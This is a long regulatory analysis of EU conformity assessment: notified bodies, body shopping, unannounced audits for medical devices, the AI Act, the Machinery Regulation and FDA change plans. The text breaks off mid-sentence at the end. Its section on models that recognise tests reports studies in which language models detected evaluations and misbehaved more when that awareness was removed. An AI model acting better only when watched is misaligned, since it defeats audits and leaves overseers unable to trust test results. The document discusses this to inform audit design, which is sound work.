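According to ICIJ, European Commission officials knew by 2008, before the reporters did, that notified bodies competing for business were routinely certifying new high-risk implants without supporting evidence. As one option, they proposed moving the assessment of such devices to the European Medicines Agency, which evaluates medicines. Manufacturers and notified bodies objected strongly, while doctors, academics and patients largely supported the idea. By 2012 the Commission had dropped it and decided to keep notified bodies but control them more tightly.

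The Medical Device Regulation, which the European Union (2017) adopted after five years of negotiation, required every notified body to apply again for designation. The Dutch health minister told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that the new rules added requirements for independence and expertise. A joint assessment team with experts from the Commission and other member states now also assesses applicants alongside the national authority. In a letter to the minister, the Dutch notified bodies (2018) called this supervision one of the great improvements of the previous decade.

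The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from more than 70 in 2012 to 58 by 2018, the latter figure coming from PMLive's *Medical devices probe uncovers need for “drastic regulatory changes”*. Far fewer held a designation when the new regulation began to apply in May 2021. The total under the new regulation later rose to 45, according to Pink Sheet's *MedTech Europe Chief Lauds Aims Of 'Implant Files' But Slams Its Methods*. Stricter designation caused part of the decline, and Brexit also removed the British bodies from the list.

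Demand for certificates rose at the same time, because devices already on sale needed new certificates under the stricter rules. In 2023 the EU gave manufacturers of these older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028 to get them, depending on the device's risk, largely because notified bodies could not process the applications in time.

Manufacturers argue that the main problem is now a shortage of assessors rather than their leniency. If a company waits a year or more for an assessor, patients wait for the device too, and a small company may run out of money first. Companies withdraw some old products because renewing the certificate costs more than the products earn. In 2008 the industry's trade association, MedTech Europe, warned that tougher rules would harm patients' access to new technology. That warning served the industry's interests, but later deadline extensions show that the shortage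 was real.

The shortage of assessors also weakens the incentive behind body shopping. A notified body with a full order book has little reason to fear losing a client, and the client may have nowhere else to go. The EU thus reduced body shopping partly by creating the shortage. Adding assessors would shorten the queues, but it would also restore manufacturers' bargaining power unless something else restrained it.

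### The AI Act's rules against shopping

Providers assess their own systems for most of the uses listed in the AI Act, which is a more direct conflict of interest than any the BMJ found. Body shopping therefore matters mainly for biometric systems and for AI in products such as medical devices.

Article 31 of the Act addresses such cases by requiring a notified body to be independent of the provider it assesses, of the provider's competitors and of anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and they may not offer consultancy that could conflict with their judgement. EVPU's offer to "cross the line" would clearly break this rule. The arrangement in Seoul is less clear-cut, because the advice came from separate companies. A notified body can also meet all these conditions and still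 depend on the provider for its next fee.

A provider that applies to a notified body under the Act's own procedure must also declare in writing that it has not submitted the same application to another notified body. This prevents a company from running two assessments at once and using whichever certificate arrives first. Medical device law already banned parallel applications in 2012, but the reporters still took the Changi hip to 14 bodies without difficulty. Most of the shopping took place through price inquiries and informal conversations, which do not count as applications.

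The declaration may be even easier to satisfy for AI than for hip implants because it refers to the *same* application. A provider whose first notified body raises awkward questions could switch to a newer language model, revise its technical documentation and apply elsewhere, truthfully stating that this application is new. Sometimes the new version will have fixed the problem, but the second assessor can't tell whether it has without knowing what the first one objected to.

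Article 45 of the AI Act partly addresses this by requiring a notified body that refuses, suspends or withdraws a certificate to inform the other notified bodies and its notifying authority. A provider therefore cannot easily take a rejected system to an assessor that doesn't know about the rejection. But if TÜV Austria's figure of one refusal in 250 is at all typical, assessors will have few refusals to report. A provider that expects a refusal can also withdraw its application first. The Medical Device Regulation requires notified bodies to tell one another about withdrawn applications, but the AI Act has no equivalent rule.

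After the metal-hip scandal, British members of parliament went further and called for a public record of every approach a manufacturer makes to any notified body in the EU, so that others could identify "forum shopping" (UK Parliament, *Tighten safety on medical implants*). Such a record would have exposed the Changi reporters at their second or third visit. It would also reveal companies' plans to their competitors and might discourage innocent questions, though a confidential register open only to assessors and authorities would reduce both problems.

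### Article 75(1e): the Commission steps in

The EU has taken the conformity assessment of a small group of AI systems out of the ordinary market. Article 75(1e), which *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) added to the AI Act, makes the Commission responsible for assessing these systems before they go on sale. The Commission can have a notified body do the work on its behalf, but the provider still pays that body directly.

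The provision applies only to systems that the AI Office supervises and for which the Act requires a third-party assessment. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees general-purpose AI models, supervises systems built on such a model when the same company or corporate group developed both. It also supervises AI systems that are, or form part of, very large online platforms or search engines. A recruitment tool built on a model rented from an unrelated developer falls outside the first category. National authorities still supervise some systems that would otherwise fall within that category, especially where a sector has its own supervisor, so they would presumably supervise AI in medical devices.

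Almost all that remains is biometrics. Jacobs and colleagues explain that even a biometric system needs a notified body only if its provider has not fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications, which are technical rules the Commission can adopt in place of harmonised standards. Separate arrangements apply to systems for police, immigration and asylum authorities, which are obvious customers for biometric identification.

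Article 75(1e) could apply, for example, to a developer that uses its own large language model to build a tool that recognises callers' emotions from their voices. That developer could still avoid outside assessment by following the standards in full, once they are available. No system needs an assessment under the provision before December 2027, when the rules for listed uses begin to apply, and perhaps only a handful will need one after that. A chat assistant does not need one just because it is powerful or has hundreds of millions of users. The provision would matter more if the Commission used its power under the Act to require notified bodies to assess systems for other listed uses, such as recruitment.

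Where the provision does apply, it removes the most important step in body shopping, provided that the Commission chooses the notified body without the provider's influence. An assessor that gets its work from the Commission has less reason to please the provider. Direct payment then matters less than in the ordinary market, although a fee negotiated between the two would bring back some of the old dependence. A flat fee fixed in advance, as in Gujarat, would largely avoid this. Gujarat's reform also included repeat measurements by somebody else, so its results cannot show whether removing the client's choice would have worked without them.

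Through the AI Office, the Commission is also the market surveillance authority for these systems, with powers to investigate, fine and order withdrawals. If a system it has approved later causes harm, it must decide whether its own assessment was at fault. The Commission does not depend on providers for business, but it may be reluctant to expose its own mistake.

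## Unannounced audits: what changed after PIP and what they would mean for AI

Assessors are less tempted to be lenient when manufacturers cannot choose them, but a manufacturer that knows the date of an audit can still deceive a strict assessor, as PIP did by hiding its gel. The law already allowed notified bodies to arrive without notice, but in 2013 the European Commission noted that they had no established practice of doing so.

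### Two reforms in 2013

The Commission adopted two measures on 24 September 2013. The first, an implementing regulation, tightened control over the notified bodies. Experts from the Commission and other member states had to help assess a notified body before its government designated it, and national authorities had to observe its auditors at work.

The second measure, the European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013), recommended that notified bodies visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years. Visits should be more frequent if the devices were high-risk or often non-compliant, or if there were grounds for suspicion. At least two auditors should spend a day or more on site. They could instead visit a subcontractor or supplier that did crucial work, such as making a key component.

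The auditors should take a recently made device, preferably from the production line, trace its critical materials and compare it with the technical documentation. If the paperwork left doubts, they should test the device. A notified body that had assessed the product should also test samples of at least three types of device, and at least every hundredth type if the manufacturer made more than 99. A notified body that had assessed the quality management system should closely examine two critical processes, one likely to go wrong and one especially important for safety.

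Auditors who need a visa cannot easily visit a factory abroad unannounced, so the Commission also recommended that the manufacturer sign an invitation in advance and leave the dates blank. The manufacturer should tell the notified body when production will stop, so that auditors do not arrive at an idle factory. The notified body should be able to end the contract if it loses access, and the manufacturer should pay for the visits, including the devices and the tests.

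The recommendation created no new legal duties, but governments were to consider a notified body's readiness for unannounced audits when deciding whether to designate it. BSI's *Unannounced Audit*, a notice to the British certifier's customers, says BSI "must" introduce routine unannounced visits because its national authority expected them in the first half of 2014. That October, the notified bodies agreed on interim guidance for tests carried out during these audits, the Notified Bodies Recommendation Group's *Testing during unannounced Audits* (2014).

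One weakness was that the tests followed the manufacturer's own procedure, once the notified body had validated it. A test of how far an implant stretches before it tears may not reveal that the gel inside is the wrong one. The Commission addressed this with a separate check for regular audits. If a change of raw material could be dangerous, auditors should compare the amount bought with the number of finished products. This check does not require an unannounced visit, and it would have pointed to PIP's substitution in 2004.

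### What the Medical Device Regulation requires

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2017), known as the Medical Device Regulation, made unannounced audits compulsory but set a lower minimum frequency. Under its main assessment procedure, a notified body must audit the manufacturer at least once every 12 months and carry out an unannounced audit, at a random time, at least once every five years. It may combine the two, and it must keep its plan for unannounced audits secret from the manufacturer. Because certificates currently last no more than five years, a manufacturer may face only one unannounced audit in the life of a certificate.

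The audit takes place at the manufacturer's site and, where appropriate, at those of its suppliers and subcontractors. The auditors must test an adequate sample of finished devices, or of items from the production process, against the technical documentation. They can also take samples from the market, which the manufacturer has no chance to prepare. The notified body must decide beforehand how it will select and test both kinds of sample. If a sample does not match the documentation or the approved design, the notified body must suspend, withdraw or restrict the certificate.

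Two other rules in the regulation address problems that the French courts found in the PIP case. For the highest-risk devices, surveillance must include tests of essential parts or materials and, where appropriate, the Commission's recommended comparison of quantities. A lead auditor generally may not attend the same manufacturer's audits for more than three years in a row, which makes it harder for auditor and client to grow close.

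The effect of these visits is hard to measure. An evaluation the Commission completed in 2025 found that the medical device rules were making devices safer, but at a high and often disproportionate cost. It assessed the rules as a whole, including much stricter demands for clinical evidence, so it does not show what unannounced audits contributed. Counting the frauds the audits uncovered would not show their full effect either, because the prospect of a visit may deter fraud. The Gujarat experiment also did not isolate the effect of unannounced checks.

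The auditors' time should be a modest expense. The minimum recommended in 2013 was two auditors for one day every three years, on top of the notified body's annual audits. Travel, laboratory tests and the devices used up in testing may cost considerably more, particularly for a small company that makes expensive implants.

### The December 2025 proposal

The Commission now wants notified bodies to make unannounced visits only if they have a reason. Its *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), published on 16 December, would revise the Medical Device Regulation and the parallel law on in vitro diagnostics, such as blood tests.

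| | Current law | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Regular audits | At least every 12 months | Every two years where there are no safety issues |
| Location | Manufacturer's premises | Notified body may audit remotely |
| Unannounced audits | At random, at least every five years | "For-cause" |
| Certificates | Valid for up to five years | No maximum; periodic reviews according to risk |
| AI in medical devices | AI Act's high-risk requirements apply directly from August 2028 | Medical device law, with AI requirements added where needed |

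Manufacturers could also make some changes to a certified device without telling the notified body first.

The Commission estimates that its whole package of simplifications, not the audits alone, would save more than €3 billion a year. It did not carry out a formal impact assessment, arguing that there were no viable alternatives. Companies and business associations sent about 61% of the 427 submissions it received on the planned revision, and consumer organisations sent one.

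The industry association MedTech Europe (2026) argues that open-ended certificates and simpler control of changes would cut red tape while keeping patients safe. There is also a reasonable case for targeting audits. Auditors remain scarce, even though the number of notified bodies designated under the regulation has risen to 51, and visiting companies with clean records leaves them less time for suspicious ones.

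For-cause audits bring back the weakness of the *Schmitt* judgment, because a company that hides a fraud well gives its auditors no cause to visit. Auditors would also have fewer chances to find a fraud if regular audits were less frequent and more often remote.

Other parts of the proposal would strengthen control. The joint teams that assess new notified bodies would also help monitor existing ones at least every two years. The Commission could set notified bodies' fees, which would limit the price competition that the BMJ's reporters encountered.

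Team-NB (2026), which represents notified bodies, proposes a compromise for in vitro diagnostics called "risk-adaptive surveillance". A device's classification would determine how often auditors visit, with or without notice, and how many products and files they sample. Auditors would still make some visits without grounds for suspicion, which would also preserve work for Team-NB's members.

Member states broadly support the Commission's plan. But several are wary of the cumulative effect of so many simplifications, according to the Council of the European Union's progress report, *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (5 June 2026). Some also fear that mandatory discounts for small manufacturers would threaten notified bodies' finances.

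The most disputed point for AI is which law should govern it. In the negotiations on the 2026 amendment to the AI Act, Parliament wanted to move the AI requirements for medical devices into medical device law, but the Council wanted to keep both sets of rules and prevailed. MedTech Europe now sees the device reform as the way to reopen the question. Under the Commission's proposal, most of the AI Act would no longer apply directly to medical devices, and the Commission could add AI requirements to medical device law. The 2026 amendment also changed machinery law, so the Commission must now add AI requirements for machines by August 2028. The proposal would only allow it to do the same for medical devices, and some governments want that part strengthened.

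The proposal is not yet law. Parliament's health committee has adopted its position, as Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten* reports. The full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026). Parliament and the Council must then agree on a text, which the Commission originally expected them to adopt in the second quarter of 2027. Until the new rules apply, notified bodies must keep making random visits.

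### Surprise inspections under the AI Act

The AI Act's own procedure for notified bodies, in Annex VII, applies mainly to biometric systems. Point 5 requires periodic audits, without stating how often, and lets the notified body run additional tests on a certified system during an audit. The provider must admit the notified body to the premises where it designs, develops and tests its systems. No provision of the Act requires a notified body to visit unannounced.

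Jacobs and colleagues observe that Annex VII largely mirrors module H1 of the 2008 Decision. Module H1 expressly allows a notified body to make "unexpected visits", but Annex VII omits this provision, and the 2026 amendment did not add it. A notified body could still reserve the right to unannounced visits in its contract, although a provider choosing between assessors might prefer one that did not.

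AI in medical devices is treated differently because it goes through the assessment procedure of medical device law. While the current rules last, a company whose diagnostic software needs full assessment by a notified body must expect unannounced audits, but a company selling facial recognition does not have to.

Public authorities have much stronger powers. Under the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance, national authorities can inspect a company without notice and obtain samples of its products under a cover identity. The AI Act allows them to do both remotely.

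The AI Office has corresponding powers over the systems it supervises. Under the 2026 amendment, its officials may enter a company's premises, copy its records, question its staff and seal its offices during an inspection. They must tell the company what the inspection is about, but they need not announce it in advance or open a formal investigation first. If the company resists, they can call on the police or impose daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. Officials can enter only premises in the EU, which is a serious limitation when a developer's engineers work in California. However, the AI Office can also order the company to give it access to the system itself.

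These powers don't replace routine audits by a notified body. An authority chooses its targets and may never inspect a particular provider, but a notified body has to go back and audit every client whose system it has certified.

### What a surprise audit of an AI provider would involve

Suppose a company uses a large language model to recognise callers' emotions from their voices. An unannounced visit to its offices would achieve little, because the system runs in a data centre elsewhere and engineers could restore the certified version before the auditors began their checks. To surprise the company, auditors would need access to the live service at any time. The provider could give them login details that it agrees not to block, as the equivalent of the undated visa invitation.

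The auditor would first have to find out whether customers are using the certified version. To do this, the auditor can send recordings from the original assessment to the live service and compare the new results with the original ones. Checking the fingerprint of the model file is not enough, because the provider could show the auditor one file and run another.

Language models may answer the same input differently each time, so the comparison has to be statistical. Suppose the certified version misjudged 2% of calls and the current one misjudges 5%. In a sample of 200 calls, we would expect about 4 errors from the certified version and 10 from the current one, a difference that chance could explain. With 1,000 calls, we would expect about 20 and 50, and chance is no longer a plausible explanation. Running 1,000 recordings through a system is cheap compared with cutting open implants, although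 someone must first decide the right answers.

A provider might also treat auditors differently from customers. Volkswagen did this with its diesel cars until American regulators exposed it in 2015. The cars' software detected laboratory emissions tests and ran the full exhaust controls only then. An AI provider could direct an auditor's known account to the certified version and everyone else to a cheaper one. Auditors can prevent this by using accounts that look like any other customer's. This is easy for a chat assistant that anyone can sign up for, but for a tool sold only to call centres, the auditor would probably need a call centre's help. The 2013 recommendation offers a precedent, because it allowed notified bodies to test devices installed at a customer's location.

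The auditor needs cases that the provider has never seen as well as the old recordings, because a provider can train its system to do well on recordings it has seen. But new cases may be easier or harder than the old ones, making it hard to tell whether the system has changed. A notified body could therefore hold back part of its original collection, matched for difficulty, and use some of it at each audit. Each of these cases works only once, because the provider can keep a copy of whatever the auditor sends.

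Finally, the auditor would read the change logs, which record when the company installed a new model or altered its instructions and tools, and compare them with the changes the company had reported. As with PIP's gel, the most useful evidence may be records that the company keeps for other reasons, such as bills from a model supplier showing which version it used each month. Logs also make AI easier to audit than implants in one respect. An auditor who visits a factory once in five years sees one day's production, but a complete log covers the whole period. If the company cannot alter the log afterwards, giving notice of the audit makes little difference.

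Unannounced audits would also be harder when a company rents its model from another developer. The 2013 recommendation advised notified bodies not to sign a contract unless they got access to every crucial supplier, however long the supply chain. A small company selling a voice tool is unlikely to persuade one of the largest AI developers to admit an auditor without notice. The developer could offer something more limited, such as a signed record of which model version processed each request.

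### Models that recognise tests

Undercover accounts hide an audit from the company, but the model may still detect that it is being tested. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) tested how well leading models could distinguish tests from real use in a set of 1,000 prompts and transcripts. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92, on a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. Both did better when the transcript showed an AI agent carrying out a task than when it showed an ordinary chat.

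Some models behave differently when they recognise a test. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, examined how often models secretly broke rules or withheld information. Editing the models' written reasoning to strengthen the idea that they were being tested made them misbehave less, and removing that idea made them misbehave more. Anthropic found something similar in 2025 when it suppressed internal activity associated with recognising tests in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the model misbehaved more in some tests. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of independent experts, concluded that it was becoming more common for models to distinguish tests from real use.

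Unlike the Volkswagen engineers, who wrote software to cheat, an AI provider may not know that its model behaves better under test. It could cooperate fully with an auditor and the results could still be too favourable. Making the audit unannounced would not correct this error. More realistic test cases should reduce it, and an auditor could avoid it by examining records of real use, but those records are full of personal data and often belong to the provider's customers.

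The reliability of an unannounced test also depends on the kind of system. A face-matching program that only compares two photographs has little scope to detect that it is being tested, so a surprise test of it should be fairly reliable. General-purpose assistants have far more scope to do so, and their results need more caution.

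## Machinery: from self-declared safety to machines that learn

Notified bodies can audit only the companies that hire them, and most machine makers have never had to hire one. Under the European Union's Machinery Directive, *Directive 2006/42/EC* (2006), a company can usually assess its own lawnmower, factory robot or production line, sign a declaration and add the CE mark. A new regulation will replace the Directive in January 2027, partly because some machines now learn.

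### How makers assess their own machines

More than 700 harmonised standards support the Machinery Directive. An annex to the Directive lists 23 categories of more dangerous machinery, including chain saws and the lifts garages use to raise cars. Even in these categories, a maker can avoid a notified body by following harmonised standards that cover all the requirements for its product. Otherwise, a notified body must carry out a type examination of a sample machine or approve the maker's quality management system.

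If a standard covers every hazard of a garage lift and the maker follows it, the maker can sell the lift without an outside check. A maker that invents a locking mechanism the standard does not cover needs a notified body. This favours familiar designs and relies on makers to read the standards correctly, but some follow one standard when their product needs several.

Using a survey of companies, the European Commission's *Evaluation of the Machinery Directive* (2018) estimated that manufacturers carried out about 90% of conformity assessments on their own. Type examinations made up about 8% and approvals of quality management systems 2%. Companies and other respondents said that standards were missing for newer products, such as automated vehicles and robots that work alongside people.

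### How well self-assessment worked

Nearly three-quarters of those the Commission consulted thought the Directive had largely or entirely achieved its aim of protecting users. About 61% of respondents were companies or their associations, so this result partly reflects the industry's opinion of its own work. Accidents among plant machine operators and assemblers fell by 46% between 2008 and 2013, but the Commission could not establish a clear link between the fall and the Directive. Those years included a recession in which factories produced less, and the accident statistics don't record whether a machine was involved or whether it was faulty.

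Authorities in 13 member states checked chain saws and vehicle lifts, and found significantly more technical faults in products that had passed type examination than in self-assessed ones. All the products without technical faults were self-assessed. The comparison covered only two kinds of product, and it may be unfair to notified bodies because makers with unusual designs are more likely to need them. But the results do not support the assumption that an outside examination makes a machine safer.

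Checks after sale were sparse and uneven. Authorities in 19 countries together carried out about 7,200 machinery inspections a year between 2010 and 2013. Sweden averaged 1,904 a year, while Italy, which has a much larger machinery industry, averaged 103. Inspections found non-compliance in 6% of cases in Austria and 79% in Denmark. This gap probably reflects differences in how the authorities chose and judged machines more than differences in the machines. Around three-quarters of the businesses consulted had not had a machinery inspection in five years.

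When a member state takes an unsafe CE-marked machine off its market, it must notify the Commission, which decides whether the measure was justified. The Commission received 45 such notifications between 2010 and 2016 and had ruled on 18 of them by the time of the evaluation, each time in favour of the member state. A court later annulled one ruling on grounds unrelated to safety. The Commission could also restrict a whole group of dangerous products, but it did so only once, for certain cutting attachments for hand-held brush cutters.

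If the standard is flawed, removing one machine from the market solves little, because every other maker that follows the standard still benefits from the presumption of conformity. After a formal objection, the Commission can withdraw the standard's citation or restrict it to the parts that are adequate. The European Commission's (2024) list of machinery standards has separate columns for restrictions and withdrawals. In the more dangerous categories of machinery, a restriction can also end self-assessment, because the standard no longer covers every requirement.

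### The Finnish official and the vehicle lifts

Officials who doubt that a CE-marked machine is safe have to be careful how they say so. On 17 January 2001 Tarmo Lehtinen, an official at Finland's Ministry of Social Affairs and Health, said on television that some vehicle lifts made by the Italian company AGM-COS.MET had no locking system and put people working under them at immediate risk.

The company sued Finland and Lehtinen for lost sales. According to the *Opinion of Advocate General*, written by one of the European Court of Justice's legal advisers before the judgment, Finland replied that Lehtinen had deliberately contradicted the ministry's position and that the ministry had made this clear to the public. In April 2007 the court ruled in case C-470/03 that a state can be liable for such statements. It also left the Finnish court free to hold Lehtinen personally liable, according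 to Agence Europe's *Finland can be held responsible for damages to a company*.

The case was about responsibility for the statement, so it is weak evidence of how well anyone had assessed the lifts. But it shows one reason an authority might hesitate to warn the public. ETUI-REHS's *Market surveillance*, a commentary by a trade-union research institute before the ruling, described checks on machinery as piecemeal and said that much CE-marked equipment had safety failings. The institute saw the case as an example of how the free movement of goods puts pressure on surveillance.

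### What changes in January 2027

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, divides the more dangerous products into two lists. For those in Part B, makers can still assess their own products if they fully apply standards that cover every requirement. Products in Part A always need a notified body. The European Parliament lists six categories in Part A:

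- removable devices that transmit mechanical power, for example from a tractor to a machine
- guards for those devices
- vehicle servicing lifts
- cartridge-operated fixing tools and similar impact machinery
- safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning
- machinery with such a system built in, if nobody has sold the system separately

Garages already have to plan for the change. The Danish Technological Institute's *The new Machinery Regulation requires EU type examination of all vehicle lifts* warns that inspectors may stop a garage from using a lift that arrives in 2027 without a type examination. Lifts were among the products on which type examination had performed poorly in the 13-country check, so making it compulsory will help only if notified bodies do it better.

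The option in Part B depends on whether standards are ready. When the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the Commission, met in April 2026, the Commission had not yet published its first decision citing standards under the new Regulation. Makers of Part B machinery also need a notified body if they have no suitable standard to apply.

A product belongs in Part A if it presents a serious potential risk and meets at least one of four further conditions: missing standards, repeated serious accidents, repeated misuse of the standards, or uncertainty about how to assess the risks of a new technology. The Commission can therefore list a new technology before it has injured anyone. The European Union justified including self-evolving systems on the grounds that their dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connectivity could make harm more likely and more severe.

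Member states must also send the Commission accident data every five years, starting in July 2025. The Machinery Expert Group (2025) heard that the Commission would then have a year to analyse the data and propose any changes to the lists. This will work only if the authorities begin recording which machine was involved in each accident.

### A robot that learns to detect people

Suppose an unfenced robot arm stacks crates in a warehouse. A camera system uses a neural network to detect people and stops the arm when anyone comes too close. Stopping the arm is a safety function because a failure to stop would put people in more danger.

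If the detector keeps learning from data it collects in the warehouse, its behaviour is self-evolving and a notified body must assess it before sale. The maker's own risk assessment must cover how the system is meant to evolve. If a robot maker buys a detector that a notified body has already assessed, it does not need another outside assessment just for building the detector in.

Most detectors are frozen, meaning their parameters stay fixed after training, and it is unclear under the Regulation whether they count as self-evolving. Its preamble excludes software that is "incapable of learning or evolving" and programmed only to carry out certain automated functions. A frozen network can no longer learn, but nobody programmed it in the ordinary sense. It is also opaque and depends on data, both of which worried the legislators.

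In an article for Cristal Standards (2025), Pierrick Balaire of the testing company Intertek argues that the list includes frozen networks, because the risk comes from learned behaviour, whether it was learned before or after sale. This broad reading would bring testing companies more work. It also stretches the word "self-evolving", since a system that changes only when somebody retrains it is not changing itself. An earlier draft of the list included all software that ensures safety functions, and the legislators chose narrower wording. The narrow reading therefore seems more likely to be right, though no court has yet ruled on the question.

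The practical difference depends on how the detector reaches the market. Devices for detecting people have their own category in Part B, but an ordinary robot arm is on neither list.

| Detector | If only learning after sale counts | If learning before sale counts too |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps learning after sale | Notified body | Notified body |
| Frozen and sold separately | Notified body, unless standards cover every requirement and the maker follows them | Notified body |
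| Frozen and built in by the robot's maker | Self-assessment | Notified body |

The maker of a robot with a built-in detector therefore has the most to gain from the narrow reading. The Commission is preparing a guide to the Regulation that could clear up the question. According to IBF Solutions, a machinery safety consultancy, the draft chapters explain the safety requirements and may still change.

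### When retraining counts as a substantial modification

The Machinery Regulation has its own definition of a substantial modification. It is a physical or digital change, made after sale, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk. The change must also require either a new guard or protective device that involves altering the existing safety control system, or an additional measure to keep the machine stable or mechanically strong. Whoever makes such a modification must carry out a new conformity assessment.

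Suppose the warehouse retrains the detector on its own images, without the robot maker's involvement. People approach the arm 200 times a day. The original detector missed one approach in 10,000, or about one every 50 days. The retrained one recognises the warehouse's new uniforms better but misses crouching people more often. Overall, it misses five approaches in 10,000, or about one every ten days. The change has increased the risk, and the maker did not plan it.

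If the warehouse now needs a light curtain, a row of beams that stops the arm when someone breaks one, and has to alter the safety control system to connect it, the modification is substantial. The warehouse then becomes responsible for having the robot assessed. But it might argue that it needs no new device because it can retrain the detector again or run the arm more slowly. The definition suits a machine that needs another guard better than one whose software has become less reliable. The AI Act's test for changes has no condition about guards or mechanical strength.

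The result is different if the robot's maker supplies the same retrained detector as an update it had planned before sale. A planned change is not a substantial modification, even if it increases the risk. The maker should have considered foreseeable updates in its original risk assessment, and it remains responsible for correcting a machine that does not comply. However, the definition does not specify how precisely the maker must have described an update for it to count as planned, and a description as vague as "we will improve detection from time to time" would be a poor basis for assessing the update's risks.

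A warehouse might also retrain its detector without measuring the result. The risk would still increase, but nobody would know to ask whether a new assessment was needed.

### Why machinery left the AI Act's direct requirements

Before the 2026 amendment, a robot maker whose safety system counted as high-risk AI would have had to comply with both machinery law and the AI Act's requirements. The amendment moved machinery from Section A to Section B of the Act's list of product laws. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems do not apply directly to products in Section B, but its classification rules and some provisions on real-world testing and on amending other laws still apply.

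The Commission must instead add AI requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers granted by Parliament and the Council. These requirements must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements for high-risk systems and its rules on quality management, logs, post-market monitoring and serious incidents, and they must apply by 2 August 2028. Until AI standards exist under machinery law, manufacturers can gain the presumption of conformity by following the standards written for the AI Act.

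The robot illustrates the industry's case against double regulation. Two laws could mean two risk assessments for one detector and two sets of standards, which might use different terms for the same hazard. About 98% of machinery companies are small or medium-sized, and few of them have a legal department. When the Commission asked about AI for its 2018 evaluation, industry representatives already preferred new standards to new legislation. Some governments wanted more explicit legal requirements, and one suggestion was to incorporate Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

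Parliament and the Council accepted that the two laws "might lead to overlaps". Yet the preamble to the same amendment says that the AI Act complements product laws without duplicating them, and that manufacturers can already include AI risks in their existing risk and quality management systems. For products still in Section A, the Commission can lift individual AI Act duties where sector law gives equivalent protection. Doing the same for machinery would have been more cautious, but manufacturers would still have had to work with two laws.

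Critics of the transfer can object first to the timing. Under current law, the AI Act's requirements will start to apply to medical devices in August 2028 without further legislation. The corresponding requirements for robots will apply then only if the Commission has written them, and either Parliament or the Council can block them. If the Commission is late, robots will still be subject to the Machinery Regulation's existing safety requirements, but not to the new AI requirements.

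Jacobs and colleagues, writing before the transfer, noted that no conformity assessment procedure covered the AI Act's requirements for products in Section B, such as vehicles. Machinery is in a better position, because the Machinery Regulation has its own assessment procedures and the Commission has a deadline for adding the AI requirements. Once the Commission adds them, the objection will mostly no longer apply to machinery.

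The transfer could still weaken protection in other ways. The AI Act also protects fundamental rights, whereas the Commission must add "health and safety requirements" to machinery law. If a detector misses people with dark skin more often, that is a safety problem as well as discrimination, but other kinds of unfair treatment may be harder to treat as safety problems. The list of AI Act provisions that the Commission must reflect also omits deployers' duties, so it doesn't oblige the Commission to write rules for the warehouse that runs the robot.

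The new requirements will also cover only AI that the AI Act classifies as high-risk, and for machinery that classification depends on whether the product needs an outside assessment. On the narrow reading of "self-evolving", the maker of a robot with a built-in frozen detector can assess the robot without an outside body, so the new AI requirements will not apply to the detector. The same detector could fall under them if it kept learning after sale.

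## Approving changes in advance: AI medical devices in the United States and Europe

Machinery law exempts planned updates from a new assessment without specifying how precisely the manufacturer must plan them. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices for sale, asks for much more detail. In a predetermined change control plan, a manufacturer describes specific future changes to its device and how it will test them. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without applying again.

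### Why most authorised algorithms are fixed

About 97% of AI devices reach the American market through the 510(k) procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Clearance took a median of 142 days for AI devices cleared in 2025, according to IntuitionLabs' *FDA-Approved AI Medical Devices List* (2026), a guide by a consultancy. A manufacturer must normally apply again if it makes a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. At that pace, a manufacturer that retrained its algorithm every month and needed clearance for each version would have four newer versions ready before the FDA decided on the first.

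Algorithms that keep learning fit this procedure even less well, because the manufacturer has no finished version to submit. Manufacturers have therefore mostly locked their algorithms, so that the same scan always produces the same result until the company releases an update. Locking keeps the test results valid for the version on sale, but it also preserves the algorithm's faults.

The FDA proposed in a 2019 discussion paper that manufacturer and regulator agree on future changes before the first sale. It authorised the first plans for such changes as early as 2020, before it had explicit legal authority or formal guidance, according to the law firm Covington in *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). Congress granted that authority in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The FDA finalised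 its guidance in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), in August 2025. The 2024 text differed little from the 2023 draft, but Baumhardt (2025), in *Small Change*, notes that the FDA widened its scope from machine learning to all AI.

### What a plan contains: the example of Fibresolve

Fibresolve, made by the Californian company Imvaria, analyses chest scans to help doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. The FDA authorised it in 2024 together with a change plan, which the company has since used to develop a second version. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Imvaria, compare the two versions in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

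The surgeons' white paper *Regulating digital surgery to balance safety and innovation* lists the three parts of a plan: a description of the modifications, a modification protocol and an impact assessment. The description limits what the manufacturer may change, but a planned change can be a considerable redesign. For example, Fibresolve's first version used only the scan. The second also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath), and it combines the original neural network with a new one of a different type.

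The modification protocol covers the data, the retraining, the tests and the results an update must achieve. Fibresolve's second version had to meet the same minimum standards as the first. The company tested both versions on the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease:

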